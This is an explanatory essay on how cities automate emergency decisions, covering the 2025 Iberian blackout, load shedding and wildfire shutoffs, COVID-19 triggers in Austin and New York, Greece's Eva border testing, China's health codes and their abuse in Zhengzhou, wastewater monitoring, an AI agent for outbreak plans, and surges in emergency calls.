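Load shedding is designed for a grid with too little power, but the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage. That day, many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose.

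The voltage had been rising for nearly a minute when a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, and others followed within two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the voltage higher, until protective equipment disconnected the next plants. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

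The automatic load shedding in both countries worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps stabilize the frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) simulated a similar cascade. As the relays shed load, the voltage at the remaining plants reached 31% above normal, and those plants disconnected too. According to Modern Power Systems, the Spanish government's inquiry concluded that load shedding may have added to the overvoltage.

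Shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was unused at 12:32. Operators had to connect the reactors by hand, and they ran out of time. They had disconnected some of them shortly before, when the voltage was low during two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, the operators stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had followed an agreed procedure, but it made excessive voltage more likely.

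The investigators recommend switching reactors automatically. Their simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, though this doesn't prove faster switching alone would have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors worked properly but couldn't replace the continuous control that power stations were supposed to provide, though it had an interest in saying so. The European panel found that some conventional power stations hadn't provided the control required of them, but it also criticised the manual switching.

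Spain's voltage rules left little room for error. They allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their settings were wrong. The panel recommends keeping to the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe.

Some early commentary blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia from wind and solar power. Red Eléctrica rejected this explanation, and the panel's simulations support the company on that point. In the simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. A city or country preparing for a similar blackout should therefore spend first on voltage control and on checking protection settings. The panel also wants emergency systems to detect rapid voltage changes as well as falling frequency.

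### Who loses power first

A relay disconnects a feeder in the same way whether the feeder serves a hospital or an empty warehouse. People decide in advance which feeders each relay controls and at what grid frequency it acts, and these settings determine whose power is cut first. In Britain the regional network companies choose the settings, and E3C found that the rules don't require them to spare hospitals or any other group.

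Ofgem found that the companies used significantly different methods to choose areas for the first stage. Some considered the effects on local services more than others did. Their choices were also limited because the equipment disconnects whole areas and usually can't exclude individual sites. A company that protects a hospital also protects the homes and shops on the same feeder. If the hospital uses 2 MW on an 8 MW feeder, the company also exempts 6 MW of ordinary customers' demand and has to make the cut elsewhere.

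These exemptions can favor some social groups over others without anyone intending it. After the Texas outages, Juan Pablo Carvallo and colleagues compared nighttime satellite images of the state and found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas. The images can't show why, but an unequal result is a good reason to examine the feeder list.

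Even a technical improvement can change who loses power. One of the European panel's recommendations would stop relays from disconnecting feeders that are sending solar power back to the grid. This would avoid the waste that occurred in Britain in 2019. On a sunny afternoon, however, it would also spare neighbourhoods with many solar panels and move the cuts to places with fewer, such as districts of rented flats. A grid operator could reasonably accept that shift, but it should recognise that it is choosing it.

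A council can ask what criteria the company uses to draw up the list, how often it reviews them and whether the same districts always come first. The company may have good reason to keep the exact list secret, since it could help an attacker, but it could still publish the criteria and change the order of otherwise similar feeders each year. Hospitals and waterworks should test their back-up generators, because no list can protect them from a total blackout.

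### Cutting power to prevent wildfires

Officials have much more time to decide when the danger is that the grid itself will start a fire. Strong wind can break a power line or blow a branch onto it, and a spark in dry grass may then start a wildfire. Utilities in California reduce this risk by switching off lines before the wind arrives. They use forecasts of wind and humidity and measurements of dry vegetation to identify the lines at risk, but company officials make the final decision, usually after a day or two of warnings to customers.

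Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern California, warned customers of such a shutoff in November 2018, but then decided that the weather no longer met its criteria. One of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise. The shutoff would probably not have prevented the fire, because the programme didn't then cover lines of that voltage. The most important mistake was the programme's scope, which the company had set long before the forecast.

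PG&E then became much more willing to cut power to prevent wildfires. In late October 2019 it cut off more than 900,000 customer accounts in one series of shutoffs. The shutoffs caused harm, especially to people who depended on medical equipment at home. More than half of the mobile phone sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, stopped working, which weakened the system for telling people to evacuate during a wildfire.

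The cost-loss rule supports switching off small areas, because a smaller shutoff does less harm and is therefore justified at a lower probability of fire. Extra switches and local weather stations let a utility cut power to one exposed ridge instead of the whole town below it. Someone must still judge whether a small chance of many deaths outweighs certain hardship for thousands of households.

PG&E has also added a purely automatic measure. On dry days, the company makes the protection on many lines more sensitive, so that power goes off within about a tenth of a second if something touches a wire. The company reported that this reduced fires started by those lines by about two-thirds in 2022. It also causes outages without the warning that a planned shutoff gives. People have time to decide on a planned shutoff when a windstorm is forecast for the next day, but they can't react in time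 when a branch is already falling.

### Isolating faults and restoring power

Automation can also restore power in an ordinary storm. A fallen tree may damage only a short stretch of a feeder, but in an older network everyone beyond the circuit breaker loses power until a crew finds the damage. Automatic switches divide the feeder into sections. They detect the surge of current towards the fault, open on both sides of it, and connect the undamaged sections to a neighbouring feeder if it has enough spare capacity.

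Suppose a feeder has four sections with 1,000 customers each, and a tree hits the second. Without automation, all 4,000 customers may wait for the repair crew. Automated switches can restore power to the first section from the original substation and to the third and fourth from a neighbouring feeder, usually within about a minute, leaving only 1,000 customers waiting for the repair. If the neighbouring feeder has spare capacity for only one more section, 2,000 wait.

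EPB, the city-owned utility of Chattanooga, Tennessee, installed about 1,200 of these switches with federal support. The US Department of Energy reported that the average customer's time without power fell by 45% between 2011 and 2014, while the number of interruptions fell by 51%. The average interruption therefore became about 12% longer. Successful automation should have this effect, because it removes the short interruptions and leaves those that need a repair crew. Differences in weather may account for part of the improvement.

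This record is an argument against Sharma and Pursiainen's proposal to require human approval for every restoration. If a dispatcher had to approve each routine switching operation, the delay would often outweigh the gain in safety. But reconnecting a damaged line can be dangerous. Investigators concluded that the fire that destroyed Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, in August 2023 began when broken power lines became live again. On days of high fire risk, a utility should therefore turn off automatic reconnection and send someone to inspect the line, even though the outage will last longer.

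Reconnecting customers too early can endanger a grid that is short of power. In Britain in 2019, two network companies restored some customers before the national control room told them to, because of how they had configured their systems. The grid's frequency had recovered enough for it to handle the added demand, but Ofgem warned that the early reconnection could have jeopardised the recovery. Remote switching also creates a route for cyberattacks.

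After a total blackout, restoration takes hours and needs much more human coordination. Operators have to start some power stations without outside electricity, build small working grids around them and then join these together. Power Magazine reports that several start-up attempts failed in Spain and the affected regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone links at some network companies and power stations also failed. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored soon after midnight and Spain's at about 04:00. The panel recommends back-up communications that last 24 hours and realistic start-up tests every three years.

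### Controllers that learn to run a grid

Relays act within seconds, and restoring power takes hours. When a line is overloaded, operators often have a few minutes to stop it from failing. They can reroute power by changing how lines connect at a substation, but there are too many possible arrangements to try them all. If ten lines and other elements can each connect to either of two conductors in a substation, there are 2^9, or 512, different arrangements. Two such substations together have more than 260,000.

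In 2019 the French grid operator RTE started a series of contests, called Learning to Run a Power Network, to see whether software could learn this job. A program controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It could observe demand, generation, the load on each line and switch positions. It could change connections at substations, reconnect lines and, in later rounds, adjust the output of power stations. The simulation ended early if overloads spread and caused a blackout.

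A round in 2020 added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won with a learned controller, though it still failed in some scenarios. Successful entries from this period commonly combined learning with ordinary rules, such as doing nothing while all the lines were safe. Many narrowed the choice to a few hundred useful actions and tested the most promising in a simulator before acting. AI has advanced so much since then that these results are a poor guide to what a new system could do, but checking each action in a simulator still makes sense.

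The 2021 contest required the programs to warn a human operator before running into difficulty and to identify which part of the grid was at risk. They could raise only a limited number of alarms because an operator's attention is limited. A city would need to know whether a controller can give such warnings before relying on an operator to take over, since a controller that performs well but then fails without notice leaves the operator almost no time to help.

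The contests mainly tested slow overloads, and their simulator did not reproduce the fast electrical changes that brought down the Iberian grid. A controller could therefore score very well in the contests without ever being tested on that kind of failure. Training on simulations like the one in *The Iberian Blackout* could help, but even in that model, voltages rose more slowly than they did in the real event.

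Grid operators have begun by using related software for advice. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has tried a tool that proposes ways to reroute power the following day, and its staff choose among them. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of a language-model tool that reads reports of planned and unplanned equipment outages. A person must still approve any suggestion from either tool, and has far longer than two seconds to reject a bad one.

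If a learned system later controls switches directly, engineers can keep the fixed relays in place. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international guidance on adding non-AI safety functions to AI-controlled equipment. On a grid, this would let the learned controller reroute power but not change a relay's settings or stop it from acting. The relays would limit the harm from mistakes their designers had foreseen, though in Spain and Portugal the fixed protections were part of the cascade.

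## Epidemics: triggers, targeted testing and restrictions on movement

Unlike grid operators, health officials have time to meet, check the figures and argue, but infections keep growing in the meantime. The harm from a delay depends mostly on how quickly infections double.

| Infections double every | Growth in one day | Growth in one week | Growth in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.3 times | 5 times | 128 times |
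| 7 days | 1.1 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

A health department nearly always has time to spend a day checking its data. But in the fastest of these epidemics, new infections would rise from 100 to 12,800 a day during three weeks of debate.

Officials also see the epidemic late. Suppose patients enter hospital 12 days after infection, and daily infections double every three days. By the time a city has 20 admissions a day, daily infections have doubled four times since those patients were infected. Even if a lockdown stopped all growth that day, admissions would climb to about 320 a day. A city that waits until its hospitals look full therefore acts much too late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many cities tried to avoid this by setting triggers, which are published thresholds that bring a measure into force.

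### Austin's hospital trigger

Austin, Texas, adopted a trigger system in May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) is the designers' own account of how they built it. Steve Adler, the city's mayor at the time, was a co-author.

The researchers began by simulating an epidemic. Their model divides the population into people who can catch the virus, people who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. It splits these groups further by age and medical risk and tracks who needs a hospital bed. Chance affects how many people move between groups each day, so every run gives a different epidemic.

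Austin had four alert stages, from blue (the mildest) through yellow and orange to red, which in the model meant an order to stay at home. Yang and colleagues used the city's hospital records to estimate how far each stage would slow the virus. In a population with no immunity, an infected person would infect 2.29 others on average under blue, 1.45 under orange and 1.02 under red, so even red would only hold the epidemic steady. Once some people were immune, red would shrink the epidemic, but slowly, so the city had to enter that stage well before its hospitals filled.

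A computer then searched for the thresholds that would place the least burden on society without overfilling intensive care. In at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics, each lasting about a year, patients had to fit within the 331 intensive care beds that Austin had for COVID-19. The team scored the burden as 1 for a day in blue, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red.

Under the resulting rule, the city would enter yellow when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions passed 10, orange when it passed 20 and red when it passed 120. It would stay in each stage for at least two weeks. The rule depends on the cost figures, which are judgements, not measurements. One day of lockdown counts the same as ten days without indoor dining, which a restaurant owner could reasonably dispute.

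Yang and colleagues tested this rule and four others on 300 new simulations.

| Rule | What it tracks | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | Hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only | Hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect total hospital beds | Hospital admissions | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | Share of intensive care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
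| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | New cases | 42 | None in 300 runs |

The French rule led to more lockdown and far more overcrowding than Austin's. Patients reach intensive care late in their illness, so a rule based on their numbers tightens restrictions late and then has to keep them tight for longer. The Harvard rule was safe but kept the city locked down three times as long as Austin's. These results are somewhat biased towards Austin's rule, because the team designed and tested it on the same model. A different model might narrow the gaps, but intensive care numbers would probably still be a late signal.

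Using hospital admissions as the trigger was probably the system's best feature. Case counts rise and fall with the amount of testing, and deaths come weeks after infection. Admissions lag behind a good case count but are much harder to distort. Even so, Duque and colleagues (2020) warned in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, a pilot study for the Austin system, that an outbreak in a high-risk group, such as nursing home residents, could raise admissions enough to set off an unnecessary citywide lockdown.

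In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The team recalculated the thresholds and found that orange and red should start earlier. City officials delayed announcing the change until admissions began to rise, because they feared losing public trust. The delay may have been good politics, but for a time residents were watching thresholds the city no longer planned to use.

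Austin entered the red alert stage on 23 December 2020 and left it on 9 February 2021. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at just under 200 on 12 January. By late March, Travis County, which contains Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county around Houston.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trigger. Counties differ in age, income and housing, and a peak just under capacity could be partly luck. The red stage was also much weaker in practice than in the model, because the state limited what cities could order. When local officials tried to stop late-night restaurant dining over the New Year, the Texas Supreme Court blocked them. The trigger worked largely as a signal of when to be careful, so its success depended on whether people believed it.

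### New York's 3% rule

New York City promised to close its school buildings if the share of COVID-19 tests coming back positive averaged 3% or more over seven days. On 18 November 2020 the average was 3.00%, and Mayor Bill de Blasio announced that schools would close the next day. The New York City Office of the Mayor's *Transcript* (2020) of the announcement contains most of the evidence against the rule.

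Only 0.19% of people tested in the schools had been positive. That figure isn't directly comparable with the citywide one, because schools tested people at random, while many other New Yorkers sought a test because they felt ill. But the rule would have closed schools on the same day regardless of how much the virus was spreading in them. Restaurants could still serve customers indoors, and hospital admissions for suspected COVID-19 stood at 114 a day, well under the city's warning level of 200, although new cases were more than double their own warning level.

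The share of positive tests also depends on who gets tested. If 50,000 people take a test and 1,500 are positive, the share is 3%. If another 10,000 people without symptoms get tested before a family holiday and 50 of them are positive, the share drops to 2.6%, even though the city has found more infections. A rule like New York's would then keep schools open because of the extra tests.

City and state officials disagreed on the number. On the day the mayor announced 3.00%, Governor Andrew Cuomo put the city at 2.5%. The city counted each test on the day the person took it, while the state used a different method. Late results also changed the city's figures for earlier days. Two days before the announcement, Kim and Cruz (2020) reported that health officials had revised the previous day's average upwards. The city had decided to use the number it had each morning, which was sensible because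 it could otherwise have kept debating past figures indefinitely.

The most avoidable fault was that the rule included no conditions for reopening the schools. City and state officials were still working these out on the day the schools closed, so parents did not know what would allow their children to return, although they knew exactly what would trigger a closure.

The mayor dropped the rule on 29 November, when the average was 3.9%, higher than when the schools had closed. In a second *Transcript* (2020), from the same day, he said the city had learned that its safety measures worked. Each open school would now test a fifth of its pupils and staff every week, and officials would close classrooms or schools individually. About 190,000 younger children could return from 7 December, according to Michigan Public's *New York City Schools Will Reopen With New COVID-19 Testing Protocol* (2020).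 A separate state rule would still have closed schools across a region at 9%, according to Chalkbeat's *Could NYC school buildings shutter again?* (2020).

### When to commit in advance

Parents and school staff had worried a great deal about reopening, and the mayor said in the second transcript that New York had set such a strict rule in order to get the schools open. The promise to follow it probably helped the city open its schools in September, when most large American school systems stayed shut, but the same promise hurt the city in November.

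Committing to a trigger in advance is most useful when officials can predict that they will want to delay. Austin reached its trigger two days before Christmas, when any mayor would have been tempted to wait for another week of data. The city had already decided how to respond at that threshold, and residents who followed its charts could see the decision coming.

The number that triggers a measure also has to track the harm that the measure would reduce. Austin wanted to keep its intensive care units from overflowing, and admissions gave an early indication of that risk. New York wanted to keep pupils and staff safe but measured infection among everyone who took a test. If schools were causing few infections, closing them would hardly lower the citywide figure, so the rule could have kept them closed all winter without achieving much. A city can check for this fault beforehand by asking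 whether the measure, if it works, will bring the number back down.

Both cities changed their rules within months, and both had good reasons. This suggests that a trigger should be a strong default, which officials can override if they publish their reasons the same day. A determined mayor could still wait, but the public would see that waiting was a decision. The rule should also state the conditions for ending the measure.

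Software could in principle choose closures week by week instead of following a fixed threshold. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, a review of such research, describes a learned controller that decided when to close schools in a simulated influenza pandemic across Britain. It was allowed a total of only two, four or six weeks of closure. In ten test districts it came close to the best possible timing, and a policy learned jointly for 11 neighbouring districts in south-west England prevented more infections than 11 policies learned separately. This is an argument for making closure decisions regionally. But parents need a policy they can read in order to plan, and an epidemic leaves enough time for people to decide on closures.

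### How Greece chose which travellers to test

The case for automation is stronger when officials must make thousands of small decisions every day. Greece faced this problem in the summer of 2020, when it reopened to tourists but could test only about one arriving household in six. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed Eva, the system the Greek government used, and evaluated it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021). Eva was a national system, but a city with too few tests or inspectors has the same kind of problem.

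Eva ran at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings from 6 August until about the end of October. At least a day before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country, region, age and gender. According to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, the system chose whom to test, and border staff scanned each traveller's QR code and sent them either to the testing area or into the country. Tested travellers isolated themselves until their results came back a day or two later.

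Each week Eva sorted travellers into types. A statistical method called LASSO selected the few characteristics that helped predict infection. Age and gender were never among them, so Eva defined the types by country and, where one region stood out, by region.

Each day Eva estimated how common infection was in each type of traveller, using only about the last two weeks of results because older ones were a poor guide to current infection rates. Only around 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a single case could badly distort the figure for a small country. Eva therefore pulled uncertain estimates towards the average, a technique called empirical Bayes.

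In a simplified version, each country starts with 1,000 assumed tests and 2 positives, which represent the overall average. A small country with 1 positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2%, but its adjusted rate is 3 in 1,050, or 0.3%. A large country with 20 positives in 1,000 tests has the same raw rate, but its adjusted rate is 22 in 2,000, or 1.1%. Eva would rate the large country as riskier because its results are much better evidence of a problem.

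The last step was to share out the tests. Eva tried to maximise this sum over the whole season:

Infections found = sum over all types of (tests given to the type × share of the type infected)

Eva could not assign more tests than each border post had available, or more than the number of travellers of each type arriving there. Without testing, nobody knows what share of each type is infected. If Eva had tested only the types that looked riskiest, it would soon have had no recent data on the others, and an outbreak in one of their countries could have gone unnoticed.

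Suppose 0.5% of travellers from country A are infected, and Eva has enough test results to estimate this rate accurately. Its estimate for country B is 0.2%, but this is based on few recent results. Moving 100 daily tests from A to B is expected to lose 0.3 detected infections a day, but it guards against missing many more if the estimate for B is too low. If the rate in B has in fact jumped to 1%, those tests will find about one case a day, and within several days the results will raise Eva's estimate. Eva can then move 1,000 daily tests from A to B and find five more infections a day.

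Eva handled this trade-off by giving each type a risk score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. It also counted tests still at the laboratory, so that it wouldn't keep testing the same poorly known type while waiting for results.

During the peak season, in August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found. In October it found 1.36 times as many, because fewer people were arriving and Greece could test a larger share of them. Choosing whom to test helps less as that share grows, and makes no difference if everyone is tested.

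Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so these comparisons are estimates. Eva gave each type of arrival a known chance of being tested. If it tested 10% of a type, each infection it found represents about ten infected arrivals of that type; at 40%, each represents about 2.5. Adding these up gives an estimate of the total number of infected arrivals and, from that, the number random testing would have caught. The method is sound, though the people who built Eva also evaluated it.

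Random testing is also a fairly weak baseline, because most European countries judged travellers by public statistics from their home countries. Bastani and colleagues estimate that, in the peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as testing based on reported cases, deaths or positive tests would have. This comparison is the fairer measure of what learning added, and the gain is still large for the same number of tests.

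Models that used only the public statistics could barely distinguish high-risk countries from low-risk ones. Given one of each, they identified which was which 50% to 52% of the time, little better than chance. Reported cases typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days. If infections double every three days, they grow eightfold in that time.

Better targeting could make scarce tests go further, but Eva still missed most infected travellers. Random testing of about 18% of arrivals would catch about 18% of infections. If that was 54% of what Eva caught, Eva caught roughly a third. The rest entered undetected, and Greece went back into lockdown in November.

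Greek officials let Eva choose which individual travellers to test but kept larger decisions for themselves. When Eva's results showed high infection rates in a country, officials decided whether to require a negative test before departure, a requirement that cut travel from that country by about 39%. Eva's designers could have set an automatic threshold, but officials struggled to say how many tourists they would give up to prevent one infection, and they wanted to weigh other considerations. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by the same team, calls some of these choices diplomatically sensitive. This division makes sense because a wrong decision about a country affects thousands of people and its government, whereas one about a traveller leads to an unnecessary test and a day or two of isolation.

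### China's health codes

From February 2020, Chinese cities automated a much heavier restriction on movement with health codes, phone apps that showed whether a person could move around freely. Liang (2020), in *COVID-19 and Health Code*, put the number of users at 900 million or more, in over 300 cities.

People registered on the app with their name and national identity number and answered questions about symptoms, travel and contact with infected people. The app combined the answers with location data and official health records to give each person a colour. *Living in the era of codes* (Yu, 2022) reports that green allowed free movement, yellow generally meant seven days of isolation and red meant 14 days of quarantine. Most cities ran their own versions, so the same person could be green in one city and red in another.

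The authorities never published exactly how the apps assigned colours, as *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* notes, and people seeking corrections overloaded the telephone hotline. A resident wrongly marked red could not point to the rule the app had misapplied. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the app also passed people's locations to the police.

Enforcement took a lot of human work. Liu (2021) interviewed 38 users for *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* and found that guards checked phones at the entrances to housing estates, offices and shops. In some places people also had to scan a code at the door, which recorded their visit and updated their colour. Older neighbourhoods had too many entrances, so staff put up iron fences, but residents climbed over them.

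The codes were based on what phones recorded, which could differ from a person's real risk. Yu retells a story that circulated online about a plane diverted to Chengdu, then a high-risk city. The captain advised passengers to keep their phones off so that their stop would not be recorded, and their codes stayed green. The story may be embellished, but the codes did have this weakness. They also shut out people without smartphones, many of them elderly. Yu describes a bus driver who put an old man off a bus because he couldn't show a code, although he had paid his fare.

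Officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, deliberately misused the system in June 2022. Several small rural banks in the province had frozen withdrawals in April, and customers were travelling to the city to protest. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that some customers said their codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station.

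An official investigation confirmed the abuse within days. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, 1,317 bank customers received red codes, 446 of whom had already arrived in Henan. The other 871 were elsewhere, and Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* explains that their codes changed when they scanned a Zhengzhou code from home. Two senior officials in the city's epidemic control centre made the decision, and two other officials and a manager at a city data company carried it out. One of the senior officials lost his posts, the other was demoted, and the remaining three people received lesser penalties.

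People overrode software that had made no mistake, using the kind of access that a city might keep so that staff can correct errors. Human control is usually a safeguard against faulty software, but here it was the means of abuse. Automation made the abuse easy because every guard in the city was already turning away anyone whose phone showed red. Without it, officials would have needed many police officers to stop 1,317 people scattered across the country, and each officer might have questioned the order.

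Even after the punishments, Sixth Tone noted, the investigation had not explained how officials obtained the banks' customer lists. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that more depositors found their codes had turned red in early July, and many said the codes went green again as soon as they called the city's hotline. The depositors were unusually well placed to expose the scandal because they knew one another and shared an obvious grievance. A single critic with a red code would have found it much harder to prove anything.

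A city building such a system could make abuse harder. The software could block any restriction that has no linked test result or contact record, and show the person which record it used. An outside body could hold a log of every manual change. These measures would not stop officials who also control the outside body. The surest protection is to build only as much power to restrict people as the epidemic requires, and to dismantle it afterwards. China dropped most health code checks in December 2022.

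### Looking for earlier signals

Cities can avoid some harsh restrictions if they detect an outbreak sooner. An early attempt was Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 estimated influenza in the United States from internet searches. It was faster than reports from doctors, but it missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic and later overestimated badly. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. People search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill, and Google kept changing how its search engine worked. The company stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

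Sewage is a better source, because people shed many viruses whether or not they feel ill or seek a test. Staff at a treatment plant collect small samples over a day, and a laboratory measures the viral genetic material in them. Analysts usually adjust the result for water flow, because heavy rain dilutes the sewage.

Early claims often overstated how much warning sewage monitoring gives. Researchers at Yale tracked sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut, through the first COVID-19 wave in 2020. The sludge signal came one to four days before hospital admissions and six to eight days before published test results, but at most two days before the same test results when counted by the day people took the tests. Most of the lead over published results therefore came from slow reporting, which a city could also fix directly. A four-day lead over hospital admissions is still valuable in a fast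 epidemic, because infections that double every three days multiply by about 2.5 in that time.

Wastewater testing is probably most useful for diseases that doctors aren't yet looking for. In 2022 scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered young children an extra vaccine dose although nobody had been diagnosed with paralysis. In January 2025 researchers detected measles in Houston wastewater samples taken ten days before the city reported two cases among residents of the area the treatment plant served.

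Officials can't tell from a wastewater signal how many people are infected, because people shed different amounts of virus for different lengths of time. The signal would therefore be a poor trigger for closing schools across a city, but officials can use it to decide where to test. At the University of Arizona in August 2020, staff tested everyone in one student residence after a wastewater sample from the building came back positive, and found infected students without symptoms. A false alarm in a case like that wastes a few hundred tests.

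Wastewater monitoring is also much harder to abuse than a health code. A sample from a plant serving 200,000 people can't identify anyone, so officials can't use it to stop a protester at a railway station. That protection weakens as the sampled area gets smaller and largely disappears when the sample comes from a single house.

### Drafting a response with an AI agent

Once a health department knows it has an outbreak, it needs a list of who must do what, and by when. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that drafts such lists. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city's disease control centre built it on DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China.

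The agent reads a short report of an outbreak and identifies the disease from a list of eight, including cholera, dengue and COVID-19. It then retrieves every official measure for that disease from a database based on more than 40 government documents. Each entry names an action, the condition that requires it, the responsible body and a time limit. For a suspected dengue case, for instance, investigators have 24 hours to trace where the patient has been. The agent uses a language model to compare the report with the conditions and list the tasks that apply.

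The team tested it on 16 invented outbreaks, two for each disease, with 25 public health and emergency professionals who averaged 8.5 years of planning experience. Three experts scored each plan by the share of required actions it contained.

| Method | Required actions included | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People working by hand | 68.7% | 24.5 minutes |
| EpiPlanAgent, first draft | 78.0% | 1.8 minutes |
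| EpiPlanAgent, after feedback | 82.4% | 1.5 minutes |

The fairest comparison is between the manual plans and the agent's first draft, which scored about nine percentage points higher. The final version used simulated expert feedback, which the people working by hand apparently did not get. The experts also took their checklist from national guidelines, and the agent's database contained national guidelines. The test therefore mainly shows that software can look up rules more thoroughly than busy people. That is useful, since the manual plans left out almost a third of the required actions.

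The paper has some inconsistencies that call for caution. It gives the time saved as 93.9% in one place and 61.8% in another, and only the higher figure matches the reported times. It reports that 91.5% of participants found the system very or extremely helpful, which is impossible with 25 people, because 22 would be 88% and 23 would be 92%. It also states that the team randomly divided the participants between the two methods, but one table lists all 25 as users of the agent.

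Saving 23 minutes matters little in an epidemic, because infections that double every three days grow by only about 0.4% in 23 minutes. A more complete plan could matter much more if it included a task, such as contact tracing, that would otherwise have been forgotten until the next day. But the score counts only missing actions, so a plan that includes every required task could get full marks even if it also includes several useless or harmful ones.

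Language models have improved greatly since this test, and a newer one would probably miss fewer tasks, but it would still depend on the database. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't handle a new disease that has no guidelines, and it doesn't yet revise its plans as case numbers change or supplies run out. A health department could use such an agent now to check its own plan for omissions during an outbreak of a familiar disease. In the first weeks of an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease, its staff would need to write guidelines before an agent could help.

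## Emergency calls, damage maps and AI agents in the control room

An emergency call-taker has a minute or two to find out what has happened and where, while a health department has days to check an AI agent's draft plan. In a citywide disaster, control room staff must also choose whom to help first, because there are too few of them for all the callers and too few crews for all the emergencies.

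### From the first ring to the ambulance

The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how London's ambulance staff handled calls on paper. A control assistant answered, wrote the details on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for repeat reports of the same incident and passed the form to the allocator for that part of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on where each vehicle was, and a dispatcher telephoned the ambulance station or had the crew called by radio. This was supposed to take at most three minutes.

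Computers have since replaced the forms and map books, but somebody still has to work out what is wrong, where it is, how urgent it is and which vehicle to send. In Copenhagen, the police take each 112 call first and transfer medical ones to a nurse or paramedic (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The nurse or paramedic sends the ambulance and tells the caller what to do until it arrives.

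### When everyone calls at once

During the Kerr County flood of July 2025, two dispatchers at the police department in Kerrville, the county seat, answered 435 calls to 911 in about six hours. KSAT's *Kerrville Police Department to release 911 calls from July 4 floods* (2025) puts 106 of them between 4 and 5 a.m. Police figures published by KXXV also show the peak in that hour, though CBS News had placed it an hour later. With 106 calls in an hour, each dispatcher had an average of 68 seconds per call. The recordings last 23 hours in total, or about three minutes per call, though some of this was probably waiting time. If every call had needed three minutes of a dispatcher's attention, the busiest hour would have required six dispatchers.

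The dispatchers had to hang up once they had the basic facts and could do no more by phone. The Texas Tribune reports that at around 3:50 a.m. one dispatcher told a caller that help might not arrive. Extra call-takers, human or automated, could have recorded more locations and told more people to climb, even though they would not have supplied more boats or helicopters.

Emergency calls can surge far beyond what any staffing plan can handle. When an underpass in the South Korean city of Busan flooded and three people died, calls rose to about 56 times the usual number, according to Hwang's *Jeju Fire Department Builds 'Report Record Management System'*. The fire service in South Chungcheong, elsewhere in the country, doubles its staff when it expects trouble and adds seven lines to its usual 23. Once 120 calls are connected, an automatic system answers and officers call people back, according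 to Asia Business Daily's *During Typhoons and Heavy Rain, '119 Emergency Calls Surge'*. Doubling the staff makes sense on a busy night but barely helps with a 56-fold surge, and no city can afford to keep enough people on standby for one.

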